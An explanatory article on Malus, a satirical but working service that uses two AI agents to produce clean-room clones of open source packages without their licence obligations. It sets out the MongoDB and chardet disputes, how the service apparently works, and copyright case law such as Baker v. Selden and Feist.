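# Malus: the AI service that clones open source software to remove its licence

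## What Malus is and how it relates to the chardet dispute

Malus is a website that sells AI-written substitutes for open source software. A customer uploads a manifest, the file that lists a program's dependencies (the packages it needs to run), and pays a fee. AI models then write a new version of each package, with the same function but different code. The site advertises that customers can use the new versions without following the original licences: "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." Whether the law allows this is disputed.

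Dylan Ayrey, founder of the security company Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations Development Programme, built Malus as a satire that also works as a real service. They presented it on 31 January 2026 at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of open source developers in Brussels. About a month later Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, released a version he had rewritten with AI and put under a different licence. The release set off a heated argument among developers, during which Malus became widely known.

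Ayrey and Nolan started Malus in response to an earlier episode at the database company MongoDB, not as a joke about chardet. They had a site that took payments before Blanchard released the new chardet. That release made their warning topical, because the maintainer of a widely used library had now done something close to what they had acted out on stage.

### Licences, relicensing and the clean room

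Copyright automatically gives a program's author control over who may copy and change it. Open source developers keep the copyright but use a licence to give everyone else most of that control. OSnews' *Open Source Archive* quotes a definition from amendments to a Californian age verification law, which says open source licences "permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The GPL, MIT, BSD and Apache licences all meet this definition but impose different conditions.

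Copyleft licences are the most demanding, because people who distribute works based on the code must share those works on the same terms. The Linux kernel is under the GPL, so a company that ships a modified kernel has to make its changes available under the GPL too. This duty begins only with distribution, so it didn't cover companies that ran the software on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet without receiving a copy. RedMonk's *OSS* (2025) explains that the AGPL closes this gap by extending the GPL's terms to software offered over a network. Firms that sell online services are therefore wary of it. If AGPL code ended up in their product and the product counted as a derivative work (in copyright law, a work based on an earlier one, which needs the earlier owner's permission), they might have to publish source code they want to keep private. Nolan told the FOSDEM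 audience that many companies ban the licence.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, allow almost any use, including in closed commercial products, usually on condition that the user credits the authors. According to MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025), the company's security tool Kingfisher began as a fork (a copy that someone then develops separately) of Nosey Parker, an older tool under the Apache licence. MongoDB could do this without anyone's consent, provided it credited Nosey Parker's authors.

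Relicensing means releasing software under a different licence from the one it had. Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's recent Macs, moved all its code from MIT to the GPL in November 2026. It did so after people had taken its unreleased code and run it through language models to hide where it came from, according to *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (Prakash, 2026). Moving from a permissive licence to copyleft is easy because a permissive licence already lets people add stricter terms to what they build. Moving from copyleft to permissive normally requires the agreement of everyone who owns copyright in the code. An old project can have hundreds of contributors, some of whom no longer answer email, so companies that run open source projects often have contributors sign agreements in advance.

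Copyright protects how a program is written but not the idea or function behind it, so anyone can reproduce what a copyleft program does in independently written code without the owner's permission. Clean-room design is a procedure for making that independence credible. People who have never seen the original code rebuild the program from a written description, called the specification. The classic example, which PC Gamer retold in its article on Malus, is Phoenix Technologies. In the 1980s a computer could run the popular IBM software only if it had a compatible BIOS, the built-in program that sits between the hardware and the operating system, and IBM owned the copyright in its own BIOS. An engineer at Phoenix studied IBM's BIOS and wrote down how it behaved, and a colleague who had not seen IBM's code wrote a new BIOS from that document. The work took months, and Phoenix sold the result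 to computer makers.

Malus follows the Phoenix procedure with an AI model in both roles. One AI session, the reading agent, studies the original package and produces the specification. A separate session, the writing agent, writes the program, an AI clone, from that specification.

### MongoDB and TruffleHog

Ayrey's own code had already been through such a process when he took up the subject. According to the investment firm Expa (2023), he was unemployed in 2016 when he wrote a Python tool to help him earn bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. The tool became TruffleHog, and Truffle Security grew up around it. TruffleHog searches code for passwords and access keys that programmers have left there by accident, and it is licensed under the AGPL.

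A secret scanner depends on rules that each describe what one kind of key looks like. Many rules also include a way to test whether a key still works. For example, the hosting company Vercel starts its personal access keys with "vcp_", so a rule for Vercel looks for strings with that prefix and the right length and check digits. One rule is quick to write, but writing hundreds and updating them whenever a company changes its key format takes far longer, and a competitor would be glad to skip that work.

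MongoDB did skip it in 2025, according to *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, the abstract of Ayrey and Nolan's FOSDEM talk, which describes how their project began. MongoDB took thousands of lines from a copyleft project and had Cursor, an AI coding tool, recreate them for release under the Apache licence. It also left the prompts in the repository. On stage, Ayrey and Nolan said that the copyleft project was TruffleHog and that MongoDB had taken about 700 of its rules. Ayrey added that the work was so messy that some of the original code came through unchanged.

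That last detail separates the MongoDB case from what Malus sells. An AI tool that can see the original and reproduces parts of it is not working in a clean room, and the owner of the copied passages can object in the ordinary way. A stray prompt makes the objection easier to prove. Early in the talk, Ayrey raised this worry about asking a single AI model to rewrite a package it can read, and he offered the split between two agents as the answer, which in that sense makes Malus a more careful version of what MongoDB had done to him.

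Ayrey and Nolan did not name the MongoDB product, but it is probably Kingfisher, a secret scanner that MongoDB released in June 2025 and that The Stack described as a rival to TruffleHog. MongoDB gives a different account of its origin. In the launch post, the staff security engineer who wrote Kingfisher described being frustrated with the speed, inflexibility and false alarms of existing scanners. MongoDB credited Nosey Parker as the starting point and mentioned TruffleHog as a rival that was slower than Kingfisher in the company's own speed test. MongoDB's *Changelog* for Kingfisher records two later corrections on credit. Version 1.17.0 updated the introduction "to give proper attribution to Nosey Parker!", and version 1.18.0 added a NOTICE file, the usual place for such credits under the Apache licence. TruffleHog does not appear in that file. The changelog lists 601 built-in rules as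 late as version 1.92.0, after many additions, which is hard to reconcile with the speakers' figure of about 700 unless they counted differently.

So the claim about the 700 rules depends on the word of Ayrey and Nolan, and Ayrey owns a company that competes with Kingfisher. They seem unlikely to have invented it, because they made it in public, about a named company, and pointed to prompts in a repository that other people could have inspected. MongoDB's documents neither confirm nor contradict the claim. The acknowledgement that Kingfisher drew on Nosey Parker doesn't establish where the rules came from, since a developer can take a scanner's engine from one project and its rules from another.

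The outcome is not publicly known. The speakers showed the audience an email exchange, which Ayrey described as real, but did not mention a settlement or a lawsuit. MongoDB was still publishing new versions of Kingfisher in August 2026.

MongoDB would have known what the AGPL requires. It had used the licence for its own database until October 2018, when, according to RedMonk, it switched to one it had written itself. The new licence lets people read the source code but does not count as open source.

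### From the FOSDEM stage to the press

The talk ran for fifty minutes on a Saturday evening, in the conference's legal and policy track. Ayrey was used to security conferences and had never attended an open source one. Nolan, who builds software for countries' nature and climate programmes for a living, had worked in open source for more than a decade and attended FOSDEM for about as long. They performed the talk as a quarrel. Nolan played a man who has decided that open source has lost and wants to make some money as it collapses, and Ayrey played his appalled friend. Most of the talk was a history of copyright, with demonstrations of AI re-creations of a nineteenth-century bookkeeping manual, an early video game and several software packages.

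Near the end, Nolan announced that he had automated the process for whole manifests and connected the site to Stripe, a payment processor. Ayrey asked whether people in the room could open their laptops and pay him to clone all their dependencies, and Nolan said they could. The astonishment was scripted, but the announcement shows that Malus was open for business on 31 January, more than a month before the chardet dispute began.

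Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, which he had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in early March. He moved the library from the LGPL, a copyleft licence, to MIT. There is no sign that he took the idea from Malus. When later asked about the site, he said he had seen it and had not been sure at first that it was satire, "because I'm sure someone will probably make that for real eventually", which someone had already done by then.

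On 12 March Malus reached the front page of the discussion site Hacker News. The same day, in *MALUS*, a short post on a blog that many programmers read, Willison (2026) called it "brutal satire" on the "license washing" that developers were already arguing about, and admitted needing a moment to confirm it was a joke. Malus was already six weeks old, but people who discovered it that week, during the chardet argument, could easily have mistaken it for a reply to that argument.

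Around the end of March, the story spread beyond the programming world. PC Gamer published a long and fairly sympathetic account of the talk, without mentioning chardet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of harms from AI. Its entry on Malus, *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns*, classifies the service as an "AI Incident", the label for harm that has already happened, on the ground that cloning without attribution "directly violates intellectual property rights".

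An AI model wrote the entry's summary and reasoning from press coverage, and the OECD attaches a notice that the database does not represent its official views, so the entry is not an official finding of infringement. The reasoning also assumes the point that lawyers dispute. PC Gamer, describing the same talk, called the practice "seemingly legal". The entry is good evidence that Malus had attracted attention outside the software industry, but it is not evidence about the law.

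On 21 April, 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* established that Malus was a business. The technology site Futurism then relayed its interviews in *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, where Tangermann wrote that Malus was meant to shed light on something "already taking place" and gave chardet as the example. That was a fair illustration for a reader in April, but as a history of the project it reverses the order of events, because the example Ayrey and Nolan had in mind in January was MongoDB, which Tangermann does not mention.

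### A joke with a payment page

Much about Malus is plainly comic. Its name sounds like "malice", and its site offers companies "liberation" from their obligations to open source authors. The site also carries a testimonial from Chad Stockholder, engineering director of Profit First LLC, who says he felt guilty about not crediting maintainers until he noticed that guilt doesn't show up in quarterly reports. Many people still missed the joke, and some who got it wrongly described the service as a mock-up.

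Malus has a satirical sales pitch, but it is a working service that delivers code to paying customers. It belongs to a limited liability company, and 404 Media found that the company was making money and that the site "does exactly what it advertises". "It works," Nolan told the reporters. According to Tangermann, he and Ayrey built a working service because they expected developers to dismiss anything that was "just satire".

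It is harder to tell how much business Malus has done. Tangermann writes of "real paying customers", but that article draws on 404 Media's interviews, so the two reports amount to one source. Neither gives a number of customers or a sum of money, and no customer has publicly described using a clone in a real product. The reports are consistent with either a steady trade or a handful of curious programmers paying a few dollars each. This matters for any claim that Malus has itself damaged open source projects, because a clone can't take users away from the original unless someone runs it.

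The same reports, from April 2026, are also the latest firm evidence that the service was running. Whether Malus still accepts orders in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

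## How Malus turns a package into a clone

Ayrey and Nolan call the system behind Malus proprietary. Outsiders know about it from the site's sales copy, the FOSDEM talk, press interviews and a few people who tried the first steps. In all these accounts, one AI agent writes the specification and another writes the code, but the accounts differ on what the first agent can read.

### Uploading and paying

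A manifest contains package names and version numbers, not code. In a JavaScript project, the manifest is a file called package.json, which might list lodash, a popular collection of helper functions. To find out what lodash is and how big it is, Malus has to look it up in npm, the public registry where developers publish JavaScript packages for anyone to download.

According to the site, Malus also accepts requirements.txt, the usual manifest for Python, and Cargo.toml, the one for Rust. In March a programmer tried a requirements.txt that asked for a version of chardet from before the AI rewrite, but the site accepted only package.json files. So customers apparently couldn't have used Malus to clone chardet at the height of the argument over it. The programmer uploaded a JavaScript manifest instead, got a price, reached Stripe's payment page and wondered what would happen to someone who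 paid.

One order can cover up to 50 packages of up to 10 MB each. That is less than Nolan promised on stage, where he offered to clone a company's entire software bill of materials, the list of every component in a product. A package.json file normally lists only the packages the developers chose. Those packages have their own dependencies, and the full list for a web application can run to hundreds. If a clone still relied on the original package's dependencies, the customer would still have to follow their licences. Malus promises on its site that the code will have no dependencies from strangers, which suggests that each clone has to work without them. The writing agent would then have to write replacements for whatever the original used from other packages.

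Malus charges by size. Development Corporate's *AI Can Clone Open Source Software in Minutes*, a consultancy's blog post based on 404 Media's reporting, gives the rate as "a penny per kilobyte" in one place and "less than a cent" in another. The site's own price list fits the penny. It offers a replica of lodash for $13.78, the price of 1,378 KB at that rate, and npm lists lodash at about 1.4 MB. The sums are simple:

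- A package of 1,400 KB costs 1,400 × $0.01 = $14.
- A full order of 50 packages at 10 MB each is 500,000 KB, which costs about $5,000.

The programmer who reached the payment page thought Malus was charging a flat $1 per megabyte. That is a tenth of the penny rate and would reduce the price of the full order to $500. Malus may have changed its prices, or the programmer may have misjudged the rate from one order. The lodash price is better evidence because anyone can check it against the package's size.

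Package size is a crude measure of the work involved. Some packages are large only because they include data tables or several copies of the same code, and a difficult algorithm can fit in a few kilobytes. Malus charges by the kilobyte for the original package, regardless of the clone's size.

### Left-pad, by hand

Ayrey and Nolan began their talk by cloning a package by hand. They chose left-pad, eleven lines of JavaScript that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. For example, padding "7" to three characters with zeros gives "007". In 2016 the maintainer deliberately deleted left-pad, which broke software around the world that depended on it. Ayrey said it also had no licence at the time, so people were distributing it without permission. A company could want a replacement for either reason.

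The obvious method, pasting the code into ChatGPT and asking for a new version, risks copying the original. As in the MongoDB case, the tool has the original code to work from and may carry over a line or two. Telling it not to copy doesn't solve this, since someone would still have to compare the two versions. Even then, the model could have reworded every line but kept the structure.

The presenters used two ChatGPT sessions. They pasted all of left-pad's code into the first and got back a detailed specification, which was longer than the code. They copied the specification into a new session and asked for an implementation of the library, which ChatGPT produced. The demonstration took about half a minute on stage.

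The second session doesn't have the original text, so anything from the original that appears in the clone must have come through the specification or from what the model learned in training, which is a separate objection. How much of the original reaches the clone therefore depends largely on how the reading agent writes the specification.

A good specification for left-pad would describe only its behaviour. The function takes a text, a target length and, optionally, a padding character. It pads with spaces by default and returns the text unchanged if it is already long enough. A programmer could implement this in several ways, for example by adding one character at a time or by creating all the padding at once.

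A worse specification would list the original's steps, which are to subtract the text's length from the target, count upwards from there, and add one character on each pass. A writing agent that followed those steps would produce something very close to left-pad without having seen it. Yet both specifications obey an instruction to include none of the original code. The specification in the talk is longer than the program, which is a small warning sign because it has room for every step. Length alone proves nothing, though, since exact English is often wordier than code.

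Left-pad is also too small to show how well the separation works. There are so few sensible ways to write it that two programmers working independently could produce nearly the same lines. Long matching passages in a package the size of lodash would be much harder to attribute to chance, but its specification would also be far longer and take considerable work to check for leaks.

### What the reading agent reads

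In the left-pad example, the first session gets the source code. On the website, Ayrey and Nolan describe a stricter process in which the reading agents see only public documentation and never the source. The documentation includes README files (the introductory page that comes with a package), descriptions of the functions other programs can call, and type definitions, which state what kind of data each function accepts and returns.

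Outside accounts also disagree about whether the first bots work from public documentation or from the software itself. Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026) describes a first group of bots that works from public documentation, as does a post on the electronics forum Elektroda. But Development Corporate says the first agent examines "the target software" itself, and 404 Media wrote that Malus uses AI to "ingest any piece of software you give". These writers seem to be repeating what the site, the talk or Nolan told them, so the number of accounts on each side doesn't settle the question.

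The two methods would produce different clones. An agent that reads the code can record undocumented behaviour, such as what left-pad does when the padding character is the number zero instead of a string. Other programs may rely on such details without their authors knowing it. An agent that reads only documentation will miss them, but it can also pass on much less of the original. The procedure described on the website is stricter in this respect than the one Phoenix used, because the Phoenix engineer who wrote the specification had studied IBM's code.

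The stricter version also includes some code, because maintainers write type definitions as source files and README files often contain sample code. On npm, these files usually come in the same download as the program, and a JavaScript program is normally text that a model can read. Malus would have to sort the files first to keep the reading agent away from the program.

Ayrey and Nolan don't appear to have publicly explained why the left-pad demonstration differs from the method described on the site. The demonstration may have been simplified, and Malus may work as the site describes. The site refers to ten specification documents, which suggests a more organised process than the single text ChatGPT wrote on stage. But the site also has invented customers and joke guarantees, so its description is weak evidence of how Malus works. Anyone who wanted to rely on the documentation-only claim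 would need to see what Malus sends to the model.

### Writing, correcting and delivering

Plagiarism Today refers to a second group of bots, so several agents may share the writing. Malus's site does not name the AI models, and it is not publicly known whether the same model reads and writes.

It is also unclear how Malus corrects mistakes. The first draft of a sizeable program usually has some, and an AI coding tool normally finds them by running tests, reading the failures and trying again. The best tests for a clone are those the original's developers wrote. But those tests are part of the original project's code, so a writing agent that read them would no longer be working from the specification alone.

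One way round this is to run the original tests outside the writing session and send back only results, such as "for this input, the output should have been 007". Another is to have the writing agent make up its own tests from the specification, but then a mistake in the specification would go unnoticed, because the clone and the tests would share it. The human version had a similar difficulty. Ayrey and Nolan told the audience they had heard that the limits on what Phoenix's two engineers could share became a little less clear during months of back and forth. Malus may use either method or do no testing at all.

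On the site, Nolan calls the process "deliberately, provably, almost tediously legal", but outsiders can't inspect the system to verify that. To prove the separation in a particular case, Malus would have to keep a record of everything it gave each agent and every specification and correction that passed between them. There is no public example of such a record.

The finished code comes with the "MalusCorp-0" licence, which imposes no attribution, copyleft or other obligations. Its name resembles that of MIT-0, a real licence that drops the MIT licence's attribution requirement. MalusCorp-0 covers only what Malus requires of its customers, so if the clone infringes the original author's copyright, Malus can't waive that author's rights.

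The site also offers little protection if something goes wrong. It supplies the service "as is" and disclaims responsibility for "legal consequences, moral implications, or late-night guilt spirals". Its mention of offshore indemnification is a joke, and a customer facing a lawsuit would be unwise to rely on it. Nolan promised on stage that the clones would be "100%" free of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws. That offers little assurance, because new code has no entries when nobody has examined it yet.

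### The demonstrations

Besides left-pad, Ayrey and Nolan presented a series of AI re-creations, most of them to show how little time the work now takes. Later in the talk they said they had used the same process on "countless books, works, and applications".

| Original | Time they gave for the AI version | Result they described |
|---|---|---|
| left-pad | None, but about half a minute on stage | A new version of the package |
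| A nineteenth-century bookkeeping manual | About 10 minutes, mostly spent arguing about the cover | A book on sale at Amazon |
| *Spacewar!*, an early video game | About three seconds | A playable version for web browsers |
| Apple II firmware, the computer's built-in software | About an hour | Firmware that ran commands in an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine |
| IBM-compatible BIOS | Under five minutes, according to the website | No AI version in the talk |

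The three seconds for *Spacewar!* are probably stage exaggeration, since a model would normally need longer than that to write out a playable game. The BIOS figure is also doubtful. On the website, Ayrey and Nolan compare about four months of engineering at Phoenix with less than five minutes for AI. In the talk they said only that the Phoenix work took months, and they gave no time for an AI-written BIOS. The most similar software they demonstrated was the Apple II firmware, which took an hour and was "by far the hardest thing" they had tried. Five minutes may be an estimate, or the time for a first draft that nobody had tried to run.

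The Apple II firmware is the most impressive of these examples, because firmware with a serious error often won't start at all. A version that boots and carries out commands must have a good deal right, and Ayrey said he was surprised that it worked. But a few successful commands don't show whether the firmware can run the programs people wrote for the Apple II, or whether its code resembles Apple's. The evidence for *Spacewar!* is similarly limited, because Ayrey's description of the new version as almost pixel-accurate covers only how the game looks on the screen.

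The speakers also played a song from an AI-written version of the musical *Les Misérables*. They had based its lyrics on Victor Hugo's novel, which is out of copyright, rather than on the existing musical, so it is a poor example of cloning a work still under copyright.

Nolan then listed packages he had cloned because they had caused trouble for their users. One was log4j, a Java library that programs use to log events. In 2021 security researchers found a flaw in it that let attackers take over a computer by getting it to log a specially written text. Nolan said that because he had cloned log4j, people no longer needed to worry about it. He must have cloned it outside the ordering system he described, which took a JavaScript manifest.

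His reassurance is also a little hasty. The log4j flaw came from a feature that looked for instructions in the text being logged and followed them. A faithful specification would include that feature, so a faithful clone would have the same flaw. In node-ipc, another of his examples, the maintainer had added code that wiped files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses, as a protest against the invasion of Ukraine. A reading agent that described everything in that version would describe the sabotage too. A person, or the agent following instructions, has to decide which behaviour the clone should leave out.

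Ayrey and Nolan gave no test results for any of these re-creations, and didn't say how much of a clone's text matched the original. The demonstrations are good evidence that AI can quickly produce something that runs and looks right, but much weaker evidence that a customer could swap a clone into a working product.

### Whether anyone has tested a clone

Some well-informed people doubted at first that there was anything to test. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, called the website fake in her blog post *“Malus”: Is Copyleft Dead?* (2026). She reasoned that no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product as "legally distinct". That was a sensible reading of the sales copy, but it relied on the wording alone, and satirists have reasons to write things that a company's lawyers would cut.

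404 Media's reporting later resolved that doubt. Nolan said, in a remark also quoted in Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, "The Stripe charge will provide you the thing." His remark doesn't show how good the code was, and he is hardly a neutral judge of its quality.

No independent examination of a purchased clone appears to have been published, and the testimonials on Malus's site are invented. An online discussion of 404 Media's report drew 66 comments. Many were confident that the clones would be buggy, insecure or illegal, but none came from anyone who had bought one.

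For about $14, someone could test the service by ordering the lodash clone, running lodash's own tests on it and counting the failures. They could also check whether a few existing programs still work with the clone, and use a code-comparison tool to search it for passages that match the original. To see whether any matching passages came through the specification, they would need a copy of it, which only Malus could supply.

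## The authors' case: copyright relied on rewriting being slow

The history of copyright in Ayrey and Nolan's talk runs from monks copying manuscripts to the IBM PC. It supports an argument that they never set out in one place. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use.
2. Anyone could therefore take the idea and express it again, but doing so took months or years of skilled work.
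3. That cost protected authors in practice, because few rivals were willing to pay it.
4. AI can now do the work in minutes for very little money.
5. Open source licences rest on copyright, so they lose their force once anyone can cheaply get the same program without copying the protected code.

The GPL's sharing rule and the MIT licence's attribution rule are conditions that the owner attaches to permission to copy the code. Someone who hasn't copied anything protected by copyright doesn't need that permission, so they don't have to meet the conditions. This was already true in 1990, but few people could afford to rewrite software to avoid its licence.

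Ayrey and Nolan compare AI to the printing press. When monks had to write out every copy of a book, there was little need for a law against copying. Presses made copies cheap, and London publishers began to reprint one another's books. Parliament responded in 1710 with the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law. AI has now made it easy to take the ideas in a work and express them differently, which copyright law permits.

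### Selden's ledgers

The principle that copyright doesn't protect ideas is much older than software. The talk traces it to *Baker v. Selden*, from the US Supreme Court's October 1879 term. Charles Selden had written a book explaining a bookkeeping system, with sample forms at the back. The system gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping but fitted a day's, week's or month's business onto one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that worked in much the same way, with the columns in a different order and under different headings. Selden had died by then, and his widow sued Baker.

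Baker won, and the court held that copyright in a book about a system gives the author no exclusive right to the system. An inventor who wants such a right needs a patent, which the government grants only after checking that the invention is new. Getting the same monopoly through copyright, without any check, would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". In the court's example, a doctor who publishes a book about a useful medicine gets the exclusive right to print the book but not to make the medicine.

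In software, the function corresponds to Selden's system and the source code to his book. Ayrey admitted that the analogy is loose. Readers care about the words of a book, while most users don't care how a program is written as long as it works. Copyright therefore protects the part of software that customers value least, so a clone can be a good substitute.

The talk gets several details of the case wrong. Selden copyrighted his book in 1859, not 1879. Ayrey said that Baker studied the book and rewrote it in his own words, but the court described Baker's products as account books and made no finding about how he designed them. Ayrey also said that the judges discussed the typography of the tables and decided that Baker deserved a copyright of his own. The opinion contains nothing about typography, and the court held that blank account books can't be copyrighted.

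A more important slip is Ayrey's statement that copyright protects only the "exact words". The court wrote that using Selden's "methods of statement" in another book that taught the system would "undoubtedly" infringe. So changing every word does not always avoid infringement, and the same may be true of changing every line of a program.

Ayrey and Nolan used Selden's nineteenth-century manual in their demonstrations to show how little time Baker would need today. But Baker sold forms, while their version is a book that teaches the system, the kind of book the court warned about. They could publish it safely because Selden's copyright expired long ago.

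### What a rewrite cost Franklin

The talk's first software case is about Franklin Computer, which copied software instead of rewriting it. Franklin released the ACE 100, a clone of the Apple II, in 1982, almost five years after the original, according to the Computer History Museum's *Franklin Ace 100*. Franklin copied Apple's system software so that the ACE 100 could run programs written for the Apple II. Apple sued over fourteen programs.

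The dispute reached the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983). Franklin admitted the copying, which it could hardly deny because Apple programmer James Huston had hidden his name in one of the programs and the name was still on Franklin's disk.

Ayrey told the audience that Franklin had defended itself by arguing that compiled code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, was not human expression. The lower court did have doubts about compiled code, but Franklin's main argument on appeal was closer to Baker's. Franklin argued that an operating system is a method, like Selden's bookkeeping, and so free for everyone to use. The appeals court answered that Apple was claiming only its own instructions. If other people could write different programs that did the same job, Apple's version was one expression of the idea and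 copyright could protect it. The court said Franklin's wish to be fully compatible with Apple's software was a commercial goal and did not affect that question.

The ruling left Franklin free to write its own programs, but that was expensive. Apple estimated that its fourteen programs had taken 46 person-months and more than $740,000. Before the lawsuit, a Franklin engineer had spent 30 to 40 hours studying whether the company could write its own version of one of them, the Autostart ROM. He decided that it couldn't, because other software relied on too many exact locations inside the program, and he never tried. Apple produced evidence that Franklin could have written its own version, and that other companies had already written compatible systems.

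Franklin fared better than Ayrey suggests. In Ayrey's account, the rewrite took almost four years, by which time the company had run out of money and couldn't sell the result. Franklin did go bankrupt in 1984, but it emerged in 1985 and sold Apple-compatible computers until 1988, some through Sears, according to *Franklin computer rise and fall and reinvention*. These later machines had no direct copies of Apple's ROMs, which made them less compatible. The same history attributes the bankruptcy to a slump in home computers, while the Los Angeles Times article *‘Spelling Ace’ Rewrites Firm’s Future* says Apple's lawsuit had dealt Franklin a "near-fatal blow". By early 1988 Franklin was heading for its first profitable year since 1983, helped by a handheld spelling checker.

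The corrected story still supports the claim that authors were protected because rewriting was slow. Franklin could legally replace Apple's code, but doing so took years and produced a less compatible computer. The hour that Ayrey and Nolan gave for their Apple II firmware isn't really comparable to those years, because Franklin had to sell a machine that ran other companies' programs.

### Phoenix and its engineer

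The talk presents Phoenix as doing properly what Franklin had done badly. IBM had printed its BIOS code in a technical manual for the PC, so any programmer who had read the manual was a legal risk. Phoenix worked on its own BIOS from 1983 to May 1984, and the engineers who wrote it had never read IBM's manuals, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. Phoenix reportedly looked for programmers who had never written code for the type of processor in the PC. It expected IBM to sue, and computer makers would have been reluctant to buy a BIOS that could get them sued too.

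Slashdot, quoting 404 Media, credits Columbia Data Products with using this method in 1982, before Phoenix. Compaq also wrote its own BIOS, with programmers who had not seen IBM's. Compaq became the world's largest seller of PCs in the 1990s and lasted until Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2002. The talk is wrong to say that Compaq was "sued into oblivion" for its BIOS, though IBM did pursue some smaller companies that had copied its code.

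Three companies paid for a clean-room BIOS within about two years, because the market for IBM-compatible computers was worth far more than the work cost. This limits the claim that slow rewriting protected authors, since it did so only when a copier had little to gain, as is the case with most open source packages. In 1984 nobody would have hired two teams of engineers to avoid crediting the author of eleven lines of code, but someone might do it with a clone that costs a few dollars.

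Ayrey and Nolan found one of the Phoenix engineers, whom they call Dave, and showed him their AI re-creations. He said that if people had invested in a product, others shouldn't be able to copy it and make the investment worthless. They pointed out that this sounded rather like what he had done to IBM. "We did put work into it," he replied, though he granted that it was perhaps less than IBM had. When they asked about a machine that can do all of it in seconds, by their account he had no real answer.

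Dave's reply appeals to the common view that a competitor has to work for a result, not just press a button, to earn it. PC Gamer's writer similarly argues that clean-room design seemed reasonable partly because it took so much effort, and that the same can't be said of "a couple of AI bots, some prompting" and almost no time. He sets aside the time and energy that went into training the model. Training is expensive, but the model's developer pays for it, and it adds little to the price of any one clone.

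### Whether the law ever counted the work

Ayrey and Nolan then told the audience that Baker had made the same argument about his labour as Dave did in his reply, and that this was why Baker won in court.

The opinion does not support them. By the court's account, Baker denied that Selden had designed the books, denied infringing, and argued that copyright couldn't cover the material at all. The US Supreme Court ruled for him because Selden had not patented the system, which was therefore "open and free to the use of the public". It did not consider how long Baker had worked or how much he had spent. The only passage about labour quotes a judge in an earlier case, who wrote that the copyright statute "was not intended for the encouragement of mere industry". That judge was refusing a publisher copyright in a daily list of market prices, so he meant the first author's work, not a copier's.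 Still, it would be odd for a court to quote him with approval and then decide the case on how hard Baker had worked.

Some American courts later treated labour as a basis for copyright, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". The US Supreme Court ended it in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone books. Feist, which published directories covering large areas, asked eleven telephone companies in Kansas for permission to use their listings, and only Rural refused. Feist used Rural's listings anyway, after its staff checked them and added some street addresses. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

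Rural argued that Feist should have collected the information itself, by going door to door or telephoning people. That is very close to the principle Ayrey and Nolan attribute to *Baker*, that a second comer has to work for the result. The court rejected the argument because copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. Names and telephone numbers don't qualify, however much work it takes to gather them. "The primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors," the court wrote, but to promote progress. It added that letting others use the facts freely was "neither unfair nor unfortunate".

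After *Feist*, a hard-working author gets no extra protection, and a competitor who takes only what is free doesn't have to repeat the author's work. Whether an AI clone infringes therefore depends on whether it contains protected code or only the function of the original, regardless of whether it took ten minutes or four years to make. *Feist* doesn't settle which is true of a Malus clone, because the case concerned telephone listings, which are bare facts. Source code usually includes plenty of protected expression, and courts have separate tests for comparing two programs.

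A court can still consider the labour behind a program when deciding what to do about copying. The Third Circuit cited Apple's spending when it considered whether Franklin's copying would do serious harm before a trial. It wrote that failing to protect such investment would undermine copyright's aim of encouraging creativity. But Franklin had copied Apple's code, so the reasoning doesn't help an author whose code nobody has copied.

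Ayrey asked whether the Supreme Court would have ruled for Baker if re-expressing Selden's ideas had taken ten minutes. Judging by the opinion, it would have. He also asked whether lawmakers in the 1700s would have written the first copyright law differently. That question helps his case more, because a legislature can consider how long rewriting takes.

On that reading, the argument is economic. The law always let competitors rebuild a program, but rebuilding took time, which gave the original author a head start. That head start was never a legal right, but it was part of copyright's value. If it shrinks from years to an hour, copyright protects authors less, even though the law hasn't changed. This is an argument for changing the law, but it isn't evidence that the present law forbids AI clones or that it allowed clean-room design only because the work was hard.

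Since Ayrey and Nolan gave the talk, more evidence has appeared that rewriting software has become fast. Blanchard, who rewrote chardet with AI a few weeks later, said in an interview quoted by Tangermann that a job of months or years for a team "can be done in days with AI". In October, *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) described decompiled, cloned and modified software as "going viral". Blanchard's estimate is probably a better guide than the minutes and seconds in the talk, because he was making a library for other people to use. A drop from months to days would still be enough for the argument, but the argument would be weaker if testing and maintaining a clone took nearly as much work as writing it by hand used to.

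In *Feist* the US Supreme Court treated originality as a constitutional requirement, so Congress probably couldn't just extend copyright to labour and would need to create a different kind of right. The European Union created one for databases in 1996. It protects people who invest substantially in collecting data, even if the result isn't original.

### A moral right or an economic tool

Ayrey asked the audience whether they saw copyright as a moral right that maintainers deserve for their labour, or as an economic tool for getting more software written. He linked the economic view to Britain's Statute of Anne, which was called an act for the encouragement of learning. In his telling, Parliament hoped to break the publishers' monopolies by giving authors control over who could print their books. This didn't work very well, because authors sold the new right to their publishers along with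 the manuscript, for about the same money as before.

He linked the moral view to revolutionary France, where he said people thought authors deserved to keep their rights forever and leave them to their children. But the French law of 1793 gave an author's heirs only ten years. French courts later developed lasting moral rights, including an author's right to be named.

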